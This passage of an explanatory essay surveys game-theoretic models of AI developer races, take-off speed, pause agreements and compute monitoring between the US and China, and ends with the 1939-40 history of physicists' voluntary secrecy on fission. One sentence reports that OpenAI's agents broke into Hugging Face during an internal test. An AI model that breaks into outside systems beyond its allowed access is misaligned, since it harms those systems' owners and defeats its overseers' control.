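Conitzer finds it odd that everyone in a stag hunt would start RSI. He compares the developers to two tenants who like candles but share a house that may be made of extremely flammable material. The risk is high enough that neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but if the neighbour is burning candles anyway, a tenant might as well enjoy some too. The natural thing is to leave the candles unlit, and Conitzer's best explanation for why both tenants would burn them is habit. They used to burn tiny candles that gave off little heat, and now the shops sell only very large ones. AI developers may likewise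 expect one another to push ahead with RSI because everyone has always pushed ahead with everything else.

If habit is the problem, developers need a recognisable moment at which to break it. Real AI research may not offer one, since no single action starts recursive self-improvement. Conitzer suggests that people could create such a moment by agreeing on a clear red line.

### How much care to take

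For most of a race, developers choose how careful to be rather than whether to start. The best-known model of that choice is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

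A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

The simplest version has teams that know nobody's skill, including their own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

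*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety, if that comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because a team that will probably lose has little to spoil by being reckless. More enmity means less safety because losing hurts more. When skill matters more (a larger *μ*), teams are safer, because cutting corners gains them less.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

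| Race | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams' knowledge of their own and each other's skill makes these races more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to make up for its lack of skill. When every team knows where the others stand, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second-place team divided by *e*. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions, while one with a lead of *e* or more can be completely safe.

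Armstrong and colleagues found two exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, a race can be safer if teams know one another's skill than if each knows only its own. When each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can lower the risk slightly, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

In this model, trust lowers *e* by making a rival's victory easier to accept, rather than by changing what a team expects its rivals to do. Armstrong and colleagues mention several ways to do this, including sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams. Companies about to go public may find it hard to lower *e*, since their investors will probably care a great deal who wins.

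Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that more competitors increase the danger. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes into speed. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. More money per company always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes a disaster more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

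### Racing and pacing over time

Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react to one another, whereas real developers can speed up or slow down as they watch what the others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two companies that can each change their speed at any moment, where 0 is a complete pause and 1 is full speed.

The model also has a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's readiness. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the companies' top speed. Once the more capable company is above the threshold, there is a yearly rate, called the hazard, at which a disaster strikes and permanently ends both companies' profits. At or below the threshold, there is no hazard. Racing means advancing at full speed, while pacing means rising with the threshold at speed *g* so that the hazard never begins.

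A company's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a rate *β* with its rival's. When the two advance together at full speed, the profits of both grow at *α* − *β*. The companies discount future profits at a rate *r* per year. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*, and the companies start level with each other and exactly at the threshold, then each company's future is worth

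- 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) if both race for ever
- 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) if both pace for ever

in multiples of its present yearly profit. Take *r* = 0.3, *α* − *β* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5. Profits then grow by 20% a year in a race and 10% a year with pacing, and pacing is worth 5 years of present profit.

| Hazard *λ* per year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Chance of disaster within ten years of racing |
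|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 5 | 86% |

Racing and restraint are worth the same to the companies at a hazard of 0.1, where the risk exactly cancels the extra growth. Below that, both companies would rather race, even with a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. They accept this risk because the companies in the model care only about profit, so the worst outcome for them is going out of business. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if companies also considered the losses to society. The public would want them to slow down at a far lower hazard than the companies would.

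These values compare both companies racing with both pacing. They don't tell us whether one company would break away from the other, and for that the paper has separate cut-offs:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a level start at the threshold is not.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
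- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In the example, the lower cut-off is 0.1, the same hazard at which the joint values are equal. The upper cut-off depends on *α* alone. If *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.3, the upper cut-off is 0.25, so at a hazard of 0.2 the companies might race or pace. If *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.1, the upper cut-off is 0.15, so at the same hazard only pacing remains possible, although the joint values haven't changed.

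The upper cut-off comes from asking whether a leader would slow down even if its rival never will. Dropping from full speed to *g* means giving up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, but the leader escapes the hazard for a while because the hazard depends only on the more capable company's level. If the hazard is larger than the growth given up, the leader benefits from slowing down even if it does so alone, so it doesn't need to trust its rival.

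Between the cut-offs, the companies are in something like a stag hunt, where each does best to match what the other does, so trust can decide whether they race or hold back. Pacing holds in the model because a company that falls behind hurries to catch up, the leader may wait for it, and they continue together once they are level. They could also agree that if either ever leaves the path, both will race from then on.

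The lower cut-off is the most encouraging result in this literature for people who hope that developers can restrain themselves. Whenever both companies would gain by pacing from a level start, pacing is an equilibrium. The temptation to cheat that a company would feel in a single round disappears because its rival sees the cheating and responds.

That result depends on where the companies start. A pause doesn't remove the risk from capabilities already above the threshold, so a company far above it would have to give up growth for a long time and live with the hazard while it waited. In the model, such a company prefers to race for ever. If today's AI is already well ahead of safety research, as many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* fear, this is a reason to slow down early rather than go fast now and slow down later.

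Faster safety research makes restraint more valuable. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, pacing is worth 7.1 instead of 5 and beats racing even at a hazard of 0.05. But racing can also remain an equilibrium, so the companies would still have to coordinate.

### When it helps to know about rivals

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know how skilled their rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when companies hide what they have built. Both can be right, because a team in Armstrong's model makes only one choice, so it cuts corners if it discovers a close rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can also respond when a rival speeds up, and the rival holds back because it knows this.

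*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows that even in a single-choice race, whether knowledge is dangerous depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Armstrong's races are as decisive as possible, since the team with the highest score always wins. In a less decisive race, luck also affects who wins.

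A later version of the paper, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), gives the mathematics. If one of two equally skilled states gives up a tenth of full safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 65% when decisiveness is 6, but to less than 53% when decisiveness is 1. In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above roughly 6.

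Knowing how far apart they are can make rival states more or less careful. If they learn that the gap is large, they take fewer risks, because the leader is secure and the other has little hope of catching up. If they learn that it is small, they cut corners on safety. When a small lead nearly guarantees victory, close rivals cut so many corners that knowing the gap does more harm than good overall. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains too little to justify the danger, and knowing the gap does more good than harm.

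Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. Public knowledge of the real gap might have prevented the rush. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect, speeding up the race by revealing that it was close. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite as urgent, began to do so. These examples fit the theory but cannot test it, because other examples might not fit.

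For AI, the answer may change as a take-off approaches. A small lead matters little while companies overtake one another every few months. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a small lead could grow into a large one, which would make the race more decisive and public comparisons of who is ahead more dangerous. Roussel and colleagues reach a compatible result for states, finding that uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational.

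What companies need for pacing is prompt news of whether a rival is keeping to the pace. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes a version in which each model stays hidden for a fixed time before its developer deploys it. A company that secretly races for that whole time gains a lead that its rival can't undo by racing in response. With *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.3 and the other figures as before, the formula gives the longest period of secrecy that pacing can survive:

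- at a hazard of 0.2, about four and a half years
- at a hazard of 0.12, about eight months
- at a hazard of 0.11, about four months

Secrecy hardly matters when the danger is great, but it matters a lot when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh point out that embedded evaluators could shorten the time a system stays hidden. But this version of their model assumes that a hidden system does no harm until its developer deploys it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a take-off would also begin inside a company, so secrecy probably does more harm than it does in the model.

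Better monitoring can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that can each stop for good, with news of a stop reaching the rival after a random delay. Each company is either sensible or of a kind that never stops, and trust is the probability that the rival is sensible. When trust is low, both companies race until disaster strikes. When it is middling, racing for ever and stopping together are both equilibria. When it is high, the chance that two sensible companies race for ever becomes small as trust grows.

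Stopping first is safer when companies can quickly learn whether a rival has stopped, because a sensible rival will soon follow. But this also makes waiting more attractive. A company that would have stopped on an agreed date because it had no quick way to check may now prefer to keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both do this, neither will stop.

In one of the paper's examples, with an extreme hazard and a trust level of only about 8%, the companies can stop together if news takes 30 months on average to arrive. If the average delay is between about 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. A company benefits from stopping first only if the delay is below 7 months. The exact figures mean little, but the example is a reason to be wary of half-measures. An evaluator whose reports arrive late could weaken an agreed stopping date without giving any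 company the confidence to stop first.

Evaluators could avoid much of the tension between the two kinds of information by quickly telling everyone whether each company is within the agreed limit, without revealing who is narrowly ahead. In a highly decisive race, companies would then have the information they need to respond to cheating, but not the information that tempts them to cut corners.

### Different beliefs, many rivals and divided companies

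The players in these models agree about how dangerous AI is, but real developers don't, and their disagreement can lead to a race even if they trust one another completely. Suppose that in Conitzer's game where a second process adds no danger, one company puts the damage *h* at 0.5 and the other at 1.5. The optimistic company will start whatever the other does, because it expects to gain. It can say so honestly, and the worried company will believe it. The worried company then expects a payoff of −0.5 if it starts too and −1.5 if it doesn't, so it starts even though it expects a disaster.

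Evidence could help here. If the worried company can persuade the optimist that *h* is above 1, the game becomes a stag hunt and trust starts to matter. Shared test results and frank accident reports may therefore encourage restraint more than promises do, at least until developers agree about the danger. The evidence could also show that the worried company was wrong to hold back.

Most of the models also have only two players, and cooperation in a stag hunt gets harder with more. In the stag hunt at the start of this section, a company with one rival should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. With four independent rivals, any one of whom can spoil the outcome, it has to be 84% sure of each. This problem arises even without the honest mistakes behind the unilateralist's curse. Larger groups also weaken the motive to hold back. *The Tragedy of Productivity*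 (Dasdan, 2026) summarises an old result by the economist Thomas Schelling. If the gain from cheating and the total harm it does are both fixed, each member of a larger group bears a smaller share of the harm it causes, so it is more tempted to cheat.

Under ideal conditions, having many companies need not prevent restraint. Fudenberg and Koh argue in *Racing to Ruin* that if everyone can see a stop immediately, each company that stops knows the rest will see it, and so on down to the last company, which also prefers to stop. This argument requires every company to be sensible and visible, so it fails if there is a secret project.

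Each extra developer also runs dangerous tests. Armstrong's model omits this risk by letting only the winner cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues also let a careless loser cause harm, the states in their model spent less on safety, because a state could no longer protect itself through its own efforts alone.

The last omission matters most for the hope that researchers could settle the matter among themselves. The models treat a company as one person with one set of payoffs, but its researchers and shareholders may have different payoffs. A company might gain trillions and can lose no more than it is worth, while a researcher might gain a few million but could lose their life and their family. In Conitzer's terms, a company might put *h* at 0.8 while its staff put it at 5. At those values, if a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the companies face a prisoner's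 dilemma, but the researchers would hold back whatever their colleagues at other companies did.

These researchers could want restraint without trusting one another, but they would need a way to impose that preference on their employers. They can threaten to leave, but other people or AI systems can replace them, and the threat weakens as AI does more of the AI research.

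## How much slower would a take-off be?

A pact can slow its members, but the leading developer sets the speed of a take-off. If the members hold back and a developer that never joined does not, progress at the frontier slows only until that developer catches up. The length of the delay therefore depends on how much the members could slow a take-off among themselves, and how long they could keep doing so before someone passed them.

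Economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models rival companies in one country, and a companion paper models two countries. Nobody has measured a take-off, so the numbers are illustrations, but the formulas show what a delay depends on.

### How the model works

Gan's take-off begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. It runs as follows:

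1. Each company's computing power doubles every six months, whatever the company does with it. A share *x* goes to research on capabilities, 5% goes to safety research, and customers get the rest.
2. Capabilities grow in proportion to the square root of research compute, so a company needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Better models also help with research, which makes the same compute ten times as productive by the end of the take-off as at the start.
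3. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, by 0.086 a month.
4. The hazard at any moment is (danger of the present system + danger of building the next one) × e^(−*S*). A year of safety research therefore cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

Companies that put half their compute into research complete the take-off in 18 months. The first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months, and the second half, which accounts for three quarters of the danger, takes only three.

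A company that slows down has more safety knowledge at each stage, but it also spends more months exposed to that stage's dangers. If safety research produced no new knowledge, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure and so increase the risk.

The length of the take-off in months, *T*, follows from the research share *x* (in per cent):

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*)

The constant 1.83 makes *T* equal 18 when *x* is 50. If the companies halve their research share to 25%, the right side becomes 3.59 and *T* becomes 22.1, which lengthens the take-off by about four months. The delay is no longer than that because compute keeps growing, so a slower company has more chips when it reaches each stage. By the same formula, the companies would have to cut their research share to about 3.4% to double the take-off to 36 months.

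### What a common rule would gain

Gan then asks how slowly companies would choose to go. Under a rule that binds all three companies and maximises their joint payoff, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25%, which is what the companies lose by waiting a month for their profits. A company deciding alone would need a reduction of 8.3%, 33 times as much, because its slowdown removes only a third of the hazard that all three could remove together, and each month it waits improves its rivals' chances of winning the commercial prize.

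| | Research share | Length of take-off | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If every company also had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6% in a race and 4.1% under the common rule. The September accord between AI companies and the White House does not limit research speed, so in this model it does not slow the race.

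In Gan's equations, nearly all the extra time in a 69-month take-off comes at the beginning, which leaves little more time to react later. The first half would take about 64 months and the second half less than five, compared with three in a race. The second half stays under five months however small the companies' research share is, provided it is constant, because they have so many more chips by then. The risk still falls because the companies enter the dangerous second half with five years of safety knowledge.

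*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes AI scenarios, makes the same objection to fixed shares. The nonprofit's forecasters would rather slow down late, when the risk is higher and researchers have more capable AI to help with safety. They suggest limits on risk, or allowing AI research to use only models at least, say, nine months old.

### One company holding back

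Across the tables, a member's speed differs most clearly from the frontier's when only one of the three companies slows down. The arrival dates here come from putting the rivals' research shares into the formula.

| Research share of the company that slows | Rivals' research share | First rival finishes | Chance of catastrophe | If all three slowed this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 20 months | 57% | 6% |
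| 5% | 44% | 19 months | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 18 months | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, the careful company nearly stops, and the frontier arrives two months later. The rivals slow down a little, and there is one fewer dangerous project, so the risk drops from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if all three companies practised it.

A voluntary pledge by all three companies would not hold in this model either, because each would gain by speeding up again from the agreed pace. But Gan's companies choose one speed for the whole take-off, so they cannot punish a cheat by racing in response. The ability to punish cheating in this way makes restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

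### Why openness works on paper

Complete openness would slow the companies to the same pace as the common rule, without anyone enforcing a limit. If every company immediately published each finding about capabilities, they would all have the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and there would be no reward for speed. A company that advanced capabilities would also make every rival's AI more dangerous along with its own, and would have to take all of that added risk into account.

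Gan gives three reasons why real openness falls short. A company that delays publication keeps its head start in the meantime. It can also withhold some research and use it to compete, and foreign rivals can read whatever it does publish. The last problem could easily outweigh the benefit of openness, since it would give those rivals the findings they need to overtake.

### What the numbers rest on

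The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which had offered them "for the sake of example". The project offered a third figure on the same basis, that careful regulation might reduce the risk to 40%, and Gan used it to calculate how effective safety research is. He also chose the strength of the competition so that racing companies would spend exactly half their compute on research. The model adds the comparison between that race and a common rule.

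The comparison changes with the inputs:

- If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule sets research at 0.72%. By the arrival formula that is a take-off of about 48 months, and the risk falls to 3.8%.
- If racing carries a risk below about 12%, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed race, because impatience alone would push the companies past it. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10%, although they did not ask about a full-speed take-off.
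- If the take-off at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, the fit fails too. The same danger is then packed into fewer months, so a company has more to gain by getting through each stage quickly. With competition as strong as in the main case, companies facing a 12-month take-off would put everything except their safety share into research and finish in 9.4 months.

Gan's companies are also unusually patient, discounting future profits at 3% a year. Investors in AI would surely want a higher return. At a rate of 33%, the common rule's condition gives a research share of 3.1%, a take-off of about 37 months and a 33% chance of catastrophe. Impatient companies that trusted one another completely might therefore agree to add only about 19 months to the 18-month race, instead of the 51 in the headline result. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do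 to people who do not own the companies.

### Compute or ideas

All of this assumes that taking away compute slows research. How much it does depends on what limits recursive self-improvement (RSI). A cap on research compute would slow RSI a lot if the bottleneck is running experiments, but if the bottleneck is having good ideas, researchers could carry on with few chips.

Gan's square root is a guess between the two. Replacing it with other powers in the arrival formula gives a rough idea of what is at stake:

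| How research speed depends on compute | Research share cut from 50% to 25% | Cut to 0.06% |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to it | 23 months | 75 months |
| To its square root (Gan) | 22 months | 69 months |
| To its fourth root | 21 months | 53 months |
| Not at all | 18 months | 18 months |

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on how much a limit on compute would slow the search for new ideas. If ideas are harder to automate than experiments, as many of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected, they will become the scarcer input as AI takes over the rest. But if most new algorithms come from scaling up, as Pachocki describes, researchers need large computers to find them. Once AI systems are producing the ideas, those systems will need chips to run, so a limit on compute would also limit the number of automated researchers. It would do little to limit insights from people, though.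 The AI Futures Project accepts that even in a complete pause on training, human researchers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

### How far behind the outsiders are

The outsiders who matter most are Chinese developers and anyone who builds on open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Estimates of how far they trail vary a good deal.

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Public tests may understate the gap, since developers can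 prepare for questions they have seen.

The gap may also have narrowed. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the computer scientist Ion Stoica, who used to put Chinese open models six to nine months behind, said they might now be only two or three months behind. *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* ("China's AI is only two or three months behind", and Silicon Valley is restless) (Guancha, 2026) reports both his estimate and an unnamed Anthropic executive's claim, made that same week, of a six-to-twelve-month lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched a closed American model's level 93 days later, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on another index.

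Most of these figures fall between about three and nine months. They compare released models, so they exclude any models that companies on either side keep for their own research.

### How long the members could wait

A leader with a six-month lead can stop for more than six months before followers catch up. Followers learn from the leader by copying its methods and training on its models' answers, and they have less to learn as they get closer. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

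In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader and 19% from its own research. With roughly this mix, the leader can pause for about twice as long as its lead. A seven-month lead would allow a pause of about fourteen months, and Stoica's figure of two or three months would allow four to six. Both pauses would be shorter if Chinese developers rely less on American work than Gan supposes.

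The 69-month take-off fails this test badly, because American companies that kept to the common rule's pace would lose their lead after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until the end, they would have to use at least 0.85% of their compute for research, which would shorten the take-off to 47 months. Using only that much would be a poor choice, because the follower would race beside them for years, and the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world would be 72%, compared with 80% if everyone raced. The best constant share is 2.5%, which lowers the global risk to 57% and, by the arrival formula, gives a take-off of about 38 months.

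Even with a rival abroad, the companies in this model can roughly double the length of a take-off. The AI Futures Project is more cautious and thinks domestic limits could gain "at most a year or so". Gan's estimate is longer because the follower in his model does so little research of its own that it slows down when the leader does. His model also assumes that whichever country finishes first removes the danger from the other. If both countries have to complete their take-offs, the 2.5% share leaves a global risk of 83%.

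Slowing down late, as the AI Futures Project would prefer, has the worst results here. Gan tried a monthly ceiling on risk and a rule that AI research must use older models. Both made the leader's own take-off safer but raised the global risk, from 80% to 97% and 87% respectively, because the follower caught up just when both countries' systems were most dangerous. A late slowdown probably needs the rival's agreement more than an early one does.

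Members could also try to lengthen their lead. IFP, an American think tank, recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and help for companies whose models rivals are copying. In Gan's model, a follower takes 2.9 months longer to catch up if knowledge leaks half as fast, and 1.5 months longer if its own research is a quarter slower. These gains are useful, but too small to extend a one-year pause to five years.

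### Plan A

A longer delay requires the outsiders to join. The most detailed proposal for this is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends rather than predicts. In this scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen told Axios that he and his co-authors want development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios' *First look*).

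*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how two countries could limit AI capabilities without having to trust each other. Only a few firms can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments place inspectors in the factories and let new chips go only to licensed data centres. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to the same sites, where each side can monitor what the other is computing. Companies keep building better models there, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together.

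The paper predicts that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a country which hid the other 1.5% and used them for a secret project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. That limits how long the slowdown can last. Treaties also collapse, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. And better chips and algorithms will make dangerous AI easier to train, until somebody could do it on equipment too ordinary to track. The plan therefore aims to finish within a decade or two.

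How much these limits would slow a take-off depends on whether AI progress is constrained mainly by compute or by ideas. A hidden project with 1.5% of the chips would be slow only if compute is the main constraint.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan also found that cheating becomes more effective the longer a pause lasts. Both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, so their capabilities and the visible gap between them stay the same while the compute available for cheating grows every month. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to overtake a leader that kept to it. After a year of pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7.

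The other side has to notice the cheating within that time. In the paper's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1 if it is caught and both go back to racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time is about 32%. Fairly light monitoring is enough to reach that chance if inspectors have 12 months. With less time, they have to work faster to keep the same chance, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will not spend more than that on inspections.

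The table shows the last month of a three-year pause at which both countries would still agree to continue.

| Cost of monitoring | Leader can restart at once | Needs one month to restart | Needs two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the main case | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Main case | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the main case | never | never | never |

At half the cost and with an immediate restart, the pause in effect holds to the end, because after month 31.8 a country that cheated would no longer have time to overtake the other before the scheduled restart. Cheap monitoring helps more than anything else in the table. An agreement can also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research, which makes cooperation safer and, in the main case, makes the agreement last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

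Rivals have less time when they are more evenly matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and in the main case no agreement between two such countries could begin. If China closes the gap in chips, a pause will be harder to arrange than it is today.

The payoffs are invented, and changing them moves the dates a lot. With the catastrophe risks from Gan's own take-off model, racing is so dangerous in the first six months that a country that caught its rival cheating would rather let it win than start racing again, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research gradually makes the threat believable, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

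Plan A's pause would last five years, much longer than any of these. But a cheater under Plan A would be weaker than Gan's cheater, who can secretly use a whole national programme that grows throughout the pause. Under Plan A, nearly all the chips sit in monitored buildings, so a country could not use them for a breakout without being seen. The danger is then that a country breaks the agreement openly. Both sides would have enormous stocks of idle compute, and the take-off could be very fast. The AI Futures Project calls this "dry tinder", and *AI 2040* responds by proposing that each side be able to destroy the other's compute.

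### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are far from anything of this kind, but they have begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

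The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in November that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these terms limits how fast either country develops AI or lets either inspect the other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare, so a verified pause could not start soon even if both presidents wanted one.

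## Have scientists kept such agreements before?

Until inspectors and treaties exist, a slowdown would depend largely on developers keeping their word to one another. Scientists in other fields have faced the same problem. Nuclear physicists failed to agree on secrecy in 1939 but managed it a year later. Biologists stopped some of their own experiments in 1974 and again in 2012. In 2018, a Chinese researcher defied a consensus on editing human embryos. A warning about "mirror life" is too recent to judge. These famous cases may be a poor sample, because historians seldom hear about dangerous ideas that researchers quietly drop.

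### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases particles that split others. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that the leading British physicists responded coolly. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and because he had patented it, they suspected he wanted money.

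News that uranium nuclei could split reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who had moved there, raised the question of secrecy with Enrico Fermi of Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both of them wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

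Szilard needed very few people to agree. The crucial experiment would test whether a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, since those neutrons could split further nuclei. Only two groups were working on it in this way, one at Columbia and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie. But both believed that laboratories everywhere were after the same result.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to warn Joliot-Curie that extremely dangerous bombs might be possible, and promised to cable if the Americans decided to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris and mentioned his work on fission, but not secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that Szilard had given up the idea, and in March they published the news that fission releases neutrons.

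The Columbia group had found the same thing, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers, and Niels Bohr accepted the plan despite his doubts.

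Joliot-Curie refused. In his letters to Szilard that April, he accepted the principle of an agreement but said it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. He added that journals and newspapers were already reporting how much energy fission could release. Weart found other motives in later interviews with the French team. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep such an unusual pact, which seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. They might also lose the funding they wanted for developing nuclear power if somebody else published first.

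Columbia then released its papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments.

Szilard told Joliot-Curie in July that there might still be time for "a sort of second line of defense", since the most dangerous questions had not yet come up, and he was right. When he pressed an American government committee to act in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves, and by June they were doing so. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee held back the sensitive ones, showed them to a limited number of researchers and expected to publish them later with their original dates, so that their authors would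 get the credit. An outcry helped Breit after a paper from Berkeley revealed a step towards making plutonium. Its two authors had published it because they had not seen the connection with fission, an honest mistake of the kind behind the unilateralist's curse.

The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls Breit's arrangement purely voluntary and very successful. The arrangement began eighteen months before the United States entered the war and nominally still existed in June 1945. By the summer of 1940 the Germans were defeating France, and physicists who had opposed secrecy six months earlier accepted it. Breit needed no agreement from abroad. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, so a few editors could make the system work.

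### Did the secrecy hold Germany back?

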